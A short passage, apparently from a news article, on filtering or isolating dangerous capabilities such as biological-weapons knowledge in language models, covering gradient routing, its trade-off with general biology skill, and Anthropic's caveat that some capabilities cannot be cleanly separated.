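Cloud and colleagues anticipated this kind of overlap, warning that filtering out enough text to prevent a model from learning about biological weapons might also make it useless at biology. They argue that gradient routing could isolate a narrower set of abilities, but they expect it only to improve the trade-off, since removing one ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on the same knowledge. Anthropic also says that some dangerous capabilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. It has not used GRAM in any of its Claude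 models.
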